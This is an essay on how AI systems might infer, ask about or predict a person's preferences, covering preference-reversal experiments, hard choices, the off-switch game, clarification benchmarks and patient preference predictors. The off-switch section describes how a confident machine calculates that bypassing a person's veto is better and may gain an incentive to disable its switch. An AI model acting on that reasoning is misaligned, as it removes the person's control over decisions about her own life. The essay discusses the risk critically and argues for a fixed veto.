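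Preference reversals also appeared on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where patrons bet with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's report on the study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describes reversals even for bets that lost money on average.

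The effect also appears in choices that don't involve gambling. In a 1990 study that Slovic describes, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the $2,500. More than half of the people reversed their preference. In the same study, people also chose between bets and sums of cash, to test why preferences reverse in gambling. About 10% of those reversals came from circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other 90%, people's prices did not match their own choices between a bet and cash, mostly because they had priced the riskier bet too high.

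Slovic reports that two teams of experimenters removed reversals in some markets through repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether's experiments, described in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), with making reversals less frequent. The traders may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have built a consistent preference because inconsistency was penalised. Either way, they benefited from practice that nobody can get for the woman's decision.

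### What the experiments rule out

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a person has a single ranking of the options that any fair way of asking would reveal. A system that learned the student's preferences from his choices would give him the safer bet, while one that learned them from his prices would give him the riskier one. More answers of the same kind would make each system more confident in its conclusion without reducing the disagreement between them.

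The same problem affects medical decisions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. So the woman's answer, if she could give one now, might depend on which figure her doctor gave her.

But the experiments do not show that people's preferences are arbitrary. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets with nearly equal average value but different odds and winnings. Everyone would prefer winning $4 to losing $4, however an experimenter asked. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepts that people often construct preferences, but argues that much of the evidence reflects how hard they find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*,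 a commentary on his paper, he also thinks that researchers have favoured methods likely to produce evidence of constructed preferences, and that people have dormant preferences which research should explore.

If a preference is dormant, a machine might be able to predict it before the person is aware of it. Someone may have no idea whether they would like a medium pillow until they lie on one, and then know within a minute. Their neck and sleeping habits largely determined the answer beforehand, so somebody who knew enough about both could have predicted it. Similarly, the woman might turn out to be content with a failing memory, although no question put to her at 60 would have revealed this.

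*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, argues that constructed preferences are compatible with stable values. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences in layers, with passing urges at the bottom, then practical goals, then a person's sense of who she is, and broad values such as security and benevolence at the top. The upper layers tend to persist but do not determine each choice. The woman's love for her family could therefore rule out a treatment that would leave her unable to recognise them, without settling whether two years are worth some forgetfulness.

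Decisions can also change the preferences that a system later finds in the record. Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people alter their preferences while deciding. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less after choosing, especially if their initial preference was weak. If the woman had been torn between two flats at 62, she might have told everyone at 63 that she had always wanted the one she took. A system that read her messages would then find a firm preference that had not existed before the move.

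### Why a hard choice is not a tie

The bets show that people sometimes come to a decision without a single ranking of the options, but this could be a limit on how well they think. According to the philosophical argument, even a perfectly clear-headed person could lack a preference, because her values don't determine one.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might find neither option better, because the two goods are so different that nothing determines how much of one is worth how much of the other.

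Being torn like this is different from finding the options equally good. If someone offers the woman one of two identical $20 notes, she doesn't care which she gets, and adding a cent to either would be enough for her to take that one. Now suppose that neither the treatment nor comfort care seems better to her, and that her doctors find a way to make the treatment last two years and a week. She prefers this to the original treatment because she would like the extra week. If the original had been exactly as good as comfort care, the improved version would have to be better than comfort care. But she may be just as torn as before, in which case the original treatment and comfort care were not equally good to her.

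No utility function can represent these preferences. If comfort care is worth 6, the original treatment can't be worth more or less than 6, so it must also be worth 6. The improved treatment must then be worth more than 6, and she would have to prefer it to comfort care, which she doesn't. Her preferences lack completeness, one of the conditions that a utility function depends on.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Their values are comparable but can't be weighed exactly against each other, and the reasons that don't depend on the person's will favour neither option. She can then decide by committing herself to one of them. Sartre's student could commit himself to the Resistance and become someone for whom its cause comes first. He would thereby create a reason to join that he did not have before.

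A minority of philosophers reply that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and that people can't tell which. The woman's reaction to the extra week fits this reply too, because a week could easily be too small to overcome her uncertainty. So the argument shows that she does not treat the options as equal, but it can't prove that there is no hidden answer. Wang and most philosophers who work on hard choices find the reply implausible for cases like the student's, where more facts don't seem to help. Even if there were a hidden answer, a machine would face much the same practical problem if nobody could discover it.

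### Recognising a hard choice and resolving it

Wang argues that current AI agents have two problems. They can't tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference (the identification problem). Even if they could, they have no way to form a preference where they had none, the way a person does (the resolution problem).

The identification problem comes from optimisation. An agent with several objectives usually gives each a weight, adds up the results and picks the highest total. Two totals are always either different or equal, so this method cannot represent a hard choice. Another method, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Wang points out that it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because only the second provides cake, even though the choice between them is easy.

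Language models complicate the argument because they readily describe the student's choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model doing this is predicting what people write about such choices, not weighing objectives of its own. That matters if the question is whether the machine itself finds anything hard, but a system acting for the woman only needs to predict whether *she* would. Wang's other objection is more damaging here. If the woman picked Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may have preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or talked herself into it after finding the choice hard. The booking looks the same in all three cases, and few people label their choices carefully enough to teach a model the difference.

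Wang suggests an ensemble, a group of models with slightly different weights. If every model gives the same option the highest score, the agent has a preference. If the models differ, the agent treats the choice as hard. Suppose three models all subtract 3 points for the woman's memory loss, but add 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 points respectively for each year of life. The table gives the treatment's net score under each model, with comfort care at zero.

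| Length of life gained | Year worth 1.2 | Year worth 1.4 | Year worth 1.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Hard choice |
| 2 years and 1 month | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | Hard choice |
| 3 years | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2.1 | Accept |

The extra month makes the treatment better under every model, but the models still rank the options differently, so the method reproduces the pattern that distinguishes a hard choice from a tie. A large enough improvement would lead every model to rank the treatment first, which would decide the choice.

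The ensemble's weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights. A fourth model that valued a year at 0.9 points would give the three-year treatment −0.3, making an easy decision hard. With the original three models, the choice stops being hard at exactly two and a half years, although nobody's values change abruptly at that point. The models may also disagree either because the woman has no exact exchange rate between memory and time, or because she has one and the system doesn't know it. Lazzati and Metelli's proposal to keep every reward function that fits the evidence would produce the same kind of disagreement from ignorance alone. Wang insists on the distinction, but the ensemble's output does not show which case applies. The ensemble proposal also has no experiments behind it. It would still be better than a single total, because it could show the woman's relatives that the decision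 depends on a weight nobody has established.

The resolution problem is harder. A program can always pick an option at random, but the woman would still have no preference. Wang says an agent has to deliberate and change its own priorities to resolve the choice, and existing systems can modify their objectives only within frameworks that people design. Wang discusses whether greater autonomy would be worth the risk, but it would not solve the problem for a machine that acts for one person. If the machine committed itself to longer life over memory, the commitment would be the machine's own. The same is true of a human surrogate such as the woman's daughter, who can commit herself to a choice but can't do so as her mother.

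### People who would rather flip a coin

Most surveys of preferences force people to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 pairs, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

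The second group chose the coin 275 times out of 930, or about 30%. If they had chosen it only when the patients seemed equally deserving, splitting those answers evenly between the two patients should have given roughly the same result as the forced choices. Instead, it gives the less popular patient of each pair 23% of the votes, compared with 17% when people had to choose. Ignoring the coin flips gives that patient 11%.

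These figures suggest that many people who chose the coin leaned towards one patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who flipped the coin would have chosen the more popular patient in about 70% of those cases had they been forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe a pair of patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less, but most people who could flip a coin did. They could see the difference and presumably thought it a poor reason to decide who gets a kidney. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to penalise the fourth drink, which most of those people would rather have ignored.

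This result shows that a forced choice can hide a preference about how to decide. It is not clear evidence of parity, because the participants were judging strangers and may have wanted to be fair or to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tried to predict each person's indecision. They fitted several models to 20 of a person's answers and tested them on 20 more. In one model, people flip a coin when the two patients seem about equally good, and in another when both seem very deserving. No model suited everyone. The first fitted best for 27% of the 106 people who ever used the coin, and the second for 21%. The better models typically gave a probability of about 43% to the answer a person actually gave, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. So a short record of someone's answers helps predict their indecision, but only a little.

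### Predicting a decision and making it

One reply is that a preference can be predictable before it exists. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, predicted which way the reversals would go. If "as she would have wished" means what the woman would choose if she could answer now, this reply largely succeeds. A system with an accurate model of how she constructs preferences could forecast her choice, as long as someone specifies how the doctor would ask the question. If her answer would change from week to week, as people's answers often do on retest, the system could give only a probability.

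A forecast of a patient's decision doesn't do everything the decision itself would, though. A friend may be certain that she will promise to help him move house, but she has no obligation to help until she promises. On Chang's account, a hard choice is similar, because her commitment to one option would create a reason to choose it. Knowing that she would probably have committed to the treatment gives her surrogate some evidence about her character, and perhaps a sensible way to break the deadlock, but she still hasn't made the commitment.

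The reply fails if her wishes are defined as what she would endorse after informed reflection. Reflection would have to favour one option, but in a hard choice the facts and her values leave both open. A machine could simulate a year of her thinking and report the preference that emerged. But if the simulated woman settled the matter by committing herself to one option, she could have reflected just as well and committed herself to the other. The machine would then have no reason to treat either outcome as the correct one.

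Most decisions are not hard, which limits the view on any reading. The woman would rather have a flu injection than flu, and she would prefer a direct train to a slower one at the same price. Many hard choices also matter little. Wang thinks it is appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, although Chang would see something wrong even with that. An assistant that booked a trip to either city would serve the woman well enough. But this does not apply to the treatment, which is the sort of decision her relatives would most want help with.

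The woman could have said in advance how to settle such cases. At 60 she might have written, "If my values don't decide it, choose whatever we can undo, and if nothing can be undone, let my daughter decide." A system could follow this without discovering any preference about memory, because she would already have formed a preference about how to decide. This reply works best if her wishes are what her note implies, and it gives the surrogate an authority that a forecast would not. The system would still have to recognise that the choice is hard, or it would apply its own weights and never reach her instruction. Her actual note contains no such instruction, so if the choice is hard, whoever accepts or refuses the treatment has to make a decision that she left open.

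## The view that the machine should ask, defer and keep to agreed limits

While the woman is well, nobody has to make such decisions for her. If she faces a hard choice at 62, an assistant can set out the options and let her decide. Any commitment that settles the matter will then be her own. On this view, a machine should treat people this way in general. It should do the routine work, ask when it is unsure, accept correction and stay within limits the person has agreed to.

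The case for this view is that an agent can serve someone well without knowing all their preferences. An accountant may do a client's taxes well for 20 years without learning what he thinks about memory loss, because she knows which forms she can file herself and which she has to show him. Similarly, a system that predicted 73% of the woman's choices correctly would be a poor agent if it acted on every prediction, but it might be a very good one if it could pick out the doubtful predictions and ask her about them.

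### A goal that only the person knows

Russell's machine, which is unsure of people's objectives, is the best-known version of this view. Wright and Sparks explain that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to seek guidance before it acts and to let people switch it off.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gave the idea a mathematical form. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings, and both receive whatever reward the outcome has for the person. Only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it observes what she does. Because the reward is shared, a robot that sees her get coffee every morning tries to get coffee for her, whereas a robot that adopted her goals as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

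The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 points to her and a paperclip 0.49. She makes two items, and then a robot working alone can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own work, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot can then infer only that she prefers staples, not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1 point, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Her total is then 51 points instead of 46.92.

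A machine therefore has to consider that people may be teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on such games, notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's overall strategy. A person's choice of one staple and one paperclip indicates that she values them exactly equally if she is ignoring the robot, but only that the values are close if she is teaching it.

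In a simulated navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones, though a program played the person. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tries to scale up these games, earlier versions had about ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

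The game also assumes that the person has a reward function to teach. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, so they had no single ranking to pass on. A defender of the view can reply that asking, unlike predicting, gives a person the chance to form a preference. But the machine chooses the wording of the question, which can change her answer.

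### When it pays to let the person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot can act at once in a way that prevents interference, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose an assistant could move the woman's savings into an account that she can't draw on for five years. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −12, because she may need the money sooner. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows her plans and decides correctly, she will approve the move if it is good for her and block it if it is bad, so asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is 4.8 more than acting at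 once, so asking is better as long as the delay and interruption take away less than 4.8.

If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, she approves only nine-tenths of the good moves, which contributes 5.4, and lets through a tenth of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.48. Waiting is then worth 4.92, still much better than acting. The table adds a second case, in which the assistant is 95% sure the move is good.

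| What the assistant does | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Waits, and she never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waits, and she errs one time in ten | 4.92 | 8.49 |
| Waits, and she decides by tossing a coin | 0.6 | 4.45 |

If the assistant is 60% sure its move is good and there is no penalty for asking, deferring to the person stops being worthwhile when she errs more than about 44% of the time. A 2-point penalty for asking lowers that limit to about 26%. If the assistant is 95% sure and there is no penalty, the limit is only about 6%, because she has few bad moves to catch and many good ones she could block by mistake.

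Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the time and effort of asking, a machine never loses by deferring to someone who always decides correctly. For a person who makes mistakes, they give a formula for the gain from deferring when the machine's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve: σ² × s − |μ| × c. σ² measures the machine's uncertainty, s is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, μ is the machine's average estimate, and c is the chance that she overrules what it would have done. If her decisions had nothing to do with the action's value, s would be zero and her veto would be of no use.

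A machine that is certain of her preferences, and allows for her occasional errors, therefore calculates that bypassing her is better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result, that a machine will defer to an imperfectly rational person only if it is uncertain. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, since it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from.

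Sometimes bypassing the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But an assistant that weighed the woman's judgement in the same way could classify her fear of hospitals as an error and treat her refusal as something to work around. She would keep control only as long as the machine rated her judgement highly enough. This is a good reason to make her veto a fixed limit that the machine may not recalculate.

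The figures in the table suggest that such a limit would lose few points. If the assistant's 95% confidence is justified, waiting for a woman who errs one time in ten loses 0.41 points. If the assistant is overconfident and the true probability is 60%, acting without her loses 3.72. Always waiting is therefore the better policy if the chance of such overconfidence is more than about one in ten. She may also have information that the assistant lacks, for example that she is about to buy a flat.

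A fixed limit is more important if the machine can learn about an action's value from sources other than the person's decision, a possibility the off-switch game leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### Deciding when to ask

An assistant that asked about everything would save its user no work. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for when to ask and what to ask. For each possible question, the agent works out how well it could act after each answer and averages the values. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero. In the savings example, asking permission scores 4.8 minus the penalty.

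An agent gains nothing by asking a question whose answer could not change anything, however uncertain that answer is. If only aisle seats are left, it has no reason to ask whether its user prefers an aisle or a window seat. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can also change what the agent has authority to do. So asking may be worthwhile before a large payment, even when the agent is sure the user will agree.

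The rule depends on how likely and how bad each outcome would be, which a designer may have no good way to estimate. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) instead describes ARIEL, a system that decides whether an agent may share a user's data by reasoning from what she has shared before. Suppose a user once gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, and the same bank now asks for part of it for the same purpose. ARIEL approves the request, because someone who shared the whole number would presumably share part of it.

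ARIEL compares each new request with earlier ones that are identical or differ in one respect, such as the type of data or who receives it. A language model ranks the possibilities, for instance from the least sensitive data to the most sensitive. A fixed rule then extends each approval to less sensitive data and each refusal to more sensitive data. If the user had approved sharing part of her number and the bank now asked for all of it, the rule would not cover the request and ARIEL would ask her. When earlier decisions conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, and if there is a tie, it asks the user.

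Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on surveys in which people had judged imaginary cases of data sharing. ARIEL received 60 of each person's judgements and had to predict ten more. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it referred 1,203 of 5,000 requests about voice assistants (24%) and 1,339 of 3,020 about student records (44%) back to the user. When the researchers gave the model the same history and let it answer "undetermined" without ARIEL's rule, it did so for only 387 of the voice assistant requests and 695 of the student record requests.

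The requests that ARIEL sent back were harder to judge. The researchers scored predictions of approval out of 100, deducting marks both for missing real approvals and for predicting false ones. On the voice-assistant requests, the model working from the history alone scored 87.0 on those ARIEL settled and 69.6 on those it sent back. ARIEL scored 87.2 on the requests it settled, so its rule hardly improved the judgements there, and almost all of its benefit came from choosing what to ask about. On student records, the rule also improved the judgements, from 78.7 to 84.1.

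Of 20 mistakes the researchers examined, ten came from a wrong ranking, often because the history mentioned a type of recipient, such as a housemate, only once or twice. In five others, people had contradicted themselves. One person had refused to share bank details for making transactions but approved sharing them for no stated purpose.

Agents without such a rule are often bad at noticing what they don't know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary facts from programming and database tasks or added contradictions. Models succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 75–89% of tasks when given complete information, but on 4–24% when they had to notice the problems themselves and could ask a human about them.

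Models also err in different directions. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions. In trials where they asked at least one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38% of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Extra questions do not always help. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), they often brought no improvement or made the results worse. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

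Models do not seem to learn when to ask from instructions alone. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models either asked about every query or asked vague questions. They trained a model with one reward for asking only when a query was ambiguous and another for questions whose answers made the correct result more likely, and it did better than larger models. HiL-Bench also found that training improved models' judgement about when to ask, so the failure rates from early 2026 may soon be out of date.

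All of these experiments used tasks with answers that could be checked, such as writing a program that must pass a test, so researchers could reward the system for asking questions that led to a correct answer. Nobody has a correct answer to how much memory the woman would give up for another year, so the same training would be much harder to apply to the questions that matter most here.

### Standards for a good assistant

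An agent that asks and defers also needs some idea of good assistance, including how to weigh interrupting the user against making mistakes, and few users have ever formed a preference about that. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that matching the user's preferences is the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But over the years that an assistant serves someone, her preferences will change, conflict and have gaps, so the assistant needs some other standard for deciding which to follow.

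Proponents of this view argue that companies already train assistants this way, even if they describe it differently. The people who rate a model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom whether they would want it for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about the standard an assistant should meet in its role.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant does not assume that it knows a person's preferences for certain, or that her preferences in one context apply in another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without taking sides. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to harm them on her behalf. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers,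 but it should follow these standards when using what it learns.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that systems should also record values in more detail, using what they call thick models of value. A preference ranking can show that someone puts her career before her friends, but not whether she does so out of ambition or because of pressure from her family. A thick model would include her reasons and how her values support each other. If the woman's record said "comfort before a longer life, because my mother spent her last year frightened and confused", a system would have some reason to think that memory loss mattered to her as well.

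A model of this kind could also help an assistant choose better questions. The assistant could ask about endless pairs of options, so it needs a way to pick the revealing ones. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, it could ask them to choose between honesty and kindness. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Standards and value models based on what people generally think could override an unusual person's wishes. Suppose a man of 70 tells his assistant to give away nearly all his savings because he wants to live in one room. An assistant that puts values before immediate requests might treat this as an impulse and delay the payments or suggest a smaller gift. The values Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind are the man's own, but where the assistant has little record of them, it is likely to fill the gaps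 with what most people value. Edelman and colleagues want their models to pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", which could count against a man whose values most people find strange.

Flemings and colleagues found that general norms can predict an individual's decisions poorly. In predicting approvals of voice-assistant requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 using its default assumptions about what is acceptable, 59.1 when the researchers also gave it norms drawn from the survey, and 81.8 when it had the person's earlier decisions.

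One reply is that a good standard would protect the man. A conscientious lawyer checks that a client understands the eccentric will he wants and then drafts it as he wishes. An assistant could likewise confirm that the man knows he can't get the money back and then make the payments. This is persuasive, but the standards would then govern only how the assistant asks, warns and refuses, while the man's preferences would still determine where the money goes.

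### When asking stops working

Even a well-designed assistant can ask more questions than anyone will answer properly. An agent that handled 50 data requests a day would refer 12 of them to the user at ARIEL's rate for voice assistants, and 22 at its rate for student records. Flemings and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions cause "privacy fatigue", in which people stop paying attention. If the woman approved every proposal without reading it, she would be consenting without controlling anything, and letting her decide about her savings would be worth 1.2, the same as acting without her, minus the burden of asking.

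Several agents may also compete for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can each search old records for a missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or put a question in the person's queue. A successful search leaves the person more time for the other agents. Giving an agent more independent work can make it ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person, presumably because the agent can keep working while it waits for a reply.

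The woman could reduce the number of questions by agreeing to limits in advance, such as letting an assistant spend up to $100 at a time. This limit is far easier to communicate than a utility function, but it is crude. It would allow the assistant to buy a gym membership at $40 a month, which she might still be paying for years later.

Some decisions have to be made before anyone could reply. If the chance to move her savings disappears while the assistant waits, asking is worth 0 and acting is worth 1.2. She could tell it to do nothing whenever it can't reach her, but then it would also miss opportunities it was rightly 95% sure about. Doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice either, for example when a driverless car has a child in the road ahead.

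The view has least to offer when the person can no longer answer. In one version of the cooperative game, the robot first learns from the person and then acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy when acting alone is to follow its average estimate of her reward function. Uncertainty that would have made it ask no longer affects what it does. In the savings example, it would act because the average gain is 1.2, despite a four in ten chance of an outcome she would hate. A designer could make it more cautious, but neither accepting nor refusing the treatment is a cautious choice for the woman at 75. ARIEL's method would return the question to her, and because she can't answer, somebody else would have to, with little more than her note as a guide.

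## Do recorded preferences carry over to decisions the person never faced?

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors usually ask a relative, such as a husband or daughter, what the patient would have wanted. Often the patient and the relative never discussed the treatment in question. These cases are a severe test of whether recorded preferences carry over to new decisions, because nobody can ask the patient. The standard for an AI system is also fairly low, since it could be worth having if it predicts better than relatives do or helps them predict better.

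### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined the results of 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers about 151 hypothetical situations. Across 19,526 comparisons from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogate's prediction matched the patient's answer 68% of the time.

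Surrogates did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had talked about treatment beforehand. This is discouraging for machines too, since a talk about treatment is a kind of record. If it doesn't help a daughter predict her mother's answers, a transcript of it may not help a program much either. (Or perhaps the daughter forgot what her mother said, which a program would not.)

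Surrogates' accuracy also varies with the kind of decision. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically right. David Wendler, one of the reviewers, says in the interview *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* that surrogates are wrong more often when the patient's cognitive state would change radically, and that people doubt their own preferences about such cases. The treatment offered to the woman at 75 would take some of her memory, so her daughter would be guessing in a case where relatives do badly and where her mother's own preference may have been least certain.

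### Predicting from people like the patient

Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a computer program called the Patient Preference Predictor. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) had raised an early version of the idea in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. The program would find how the answers vary with those facts. It could then estimate what most people like a given patient want, even if she had never taken part.

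Suppose 70% of women in their seventies with a similar background would refuse a certain treatment. The program would predict refusal for all of them and be wrong about the 30% who would accept. A bigger survey would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it would not help the program identify the women who would accept. Even so, Earp and colleagues think such a program might well be more accurate than most relatives.

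It also has an advantage with new treatments. The woman can't say what she thinks of a treatment invented after she wrote her note, but researchers could add it to the survey and learn within weeks what other women of 75 think, although their views might differ from hers.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first proof of concept, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. Their program was up to 70.6% accurate at predicting the answer to one question: whether the person would want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. The result shows that a program can learn from some people how others will answer the same question, but it is not evidence about a treatment that nobody in the survey had considered.

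It is also unclear whether the program predicted more accurately than participants' relatives. A summary from the Technical University of Munich, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, describes a comparison with participants' own relatives in which the program did as well or better. But the passage that Earp and colleagues quote from the paper compares the program with typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy in the literature, which come from other patients and other questions. The 70.6% also needs to be compared with the score of a program that gave everyone the most common answer.

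Some of the answers may also have been based on mistaken beliefs about the chances of survival. An earlier analysis of Swiss survey data, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, compared people's wishes with their estimates of how likely a 70-year-old who is resuscitated outside a hospital is to leave hospital alive. Those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want resuscitation. A program that predicted every answer perfectly would request resuscitation for people who might have declined it had they known the odds.

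### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, S, in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She made no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based program might report that most young women like her would not want it to continue, but S might be one of those who would.

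Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from one patient. The material could include her emails, blog posts and social media posts, the treatment decisions in her health record, and transcripts of conversations with her doctor. It could also include her answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, or her choices in a game that made her trade one outcome against another. After she lost the capacity to make decisions, developers could add what her relatives say about her. They could give her health record more weight than her shopping history by showing it to the model more often during training.

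The P4 would also estimate how sure she was of her preferences and how she wanted others to decide for her, such as how far to involve her family. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) sketched a simpler forerunner, a program that would learn a utility function for each patient. A doctor would enter the patient's condition, prognosis and the treatment under consideration, and the program would estimate what the patient would prefer.

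As of February 2026, no full P4 existed, although its proposers were working on one. The closest tests used language models to predict choices between treatments. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir created 50 synthetic patients from the choices of real people in a study of cancer care. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices, each between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living much longer, limits on health and out-of-pocket cost. GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices and had to predict others.

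In later experiments by the same group, GPT-4 predicted choices correctly about 70.5% of the time, Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*. Given five earlier choices, it was right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With ten, it was right 64% of the time, and further examples added little. Few patients have made even ten decisions about cancer treatment. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the earlier patients as having homogeneous preferences, which leaves open whether a model can predict how one patient's choices will differ from another's.

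Defenders of the P4 expect better results. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations were about 85% accurate, and that similar accuracy for treatment decisions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people give the same answers themselves. The interview-based simulations' raw accuracy was 69.4%, which is the figure to compare with the surrogates' 68%.

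*Patient preference predictors revisited*, a recent critique, describes a "race for Px" to build ever more personal predictors, based on the hypothesis that finer data will bring predictions closer to what patients really want. That is plausible, but personal data have so far improved accuracy surprisingly little. A population-based program and a model shown a patient's own choices both reached about 70% accuracy, though on different tasks.

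### Training a proxy while one can still answer

A person who is well could also teach a program by working through decisions with it. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, invited 15 people aged 40 and over to train a proxy based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Six of the participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

Participants first picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last few weeks of life with a quarrelling family. For each, they said whether they would want resuscitation and why. After answering, they saw the program's recommendation and the reasons for it. They said whether they agreed and what the program should take into account,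 and it used their latest comments and settings in the next scenario.

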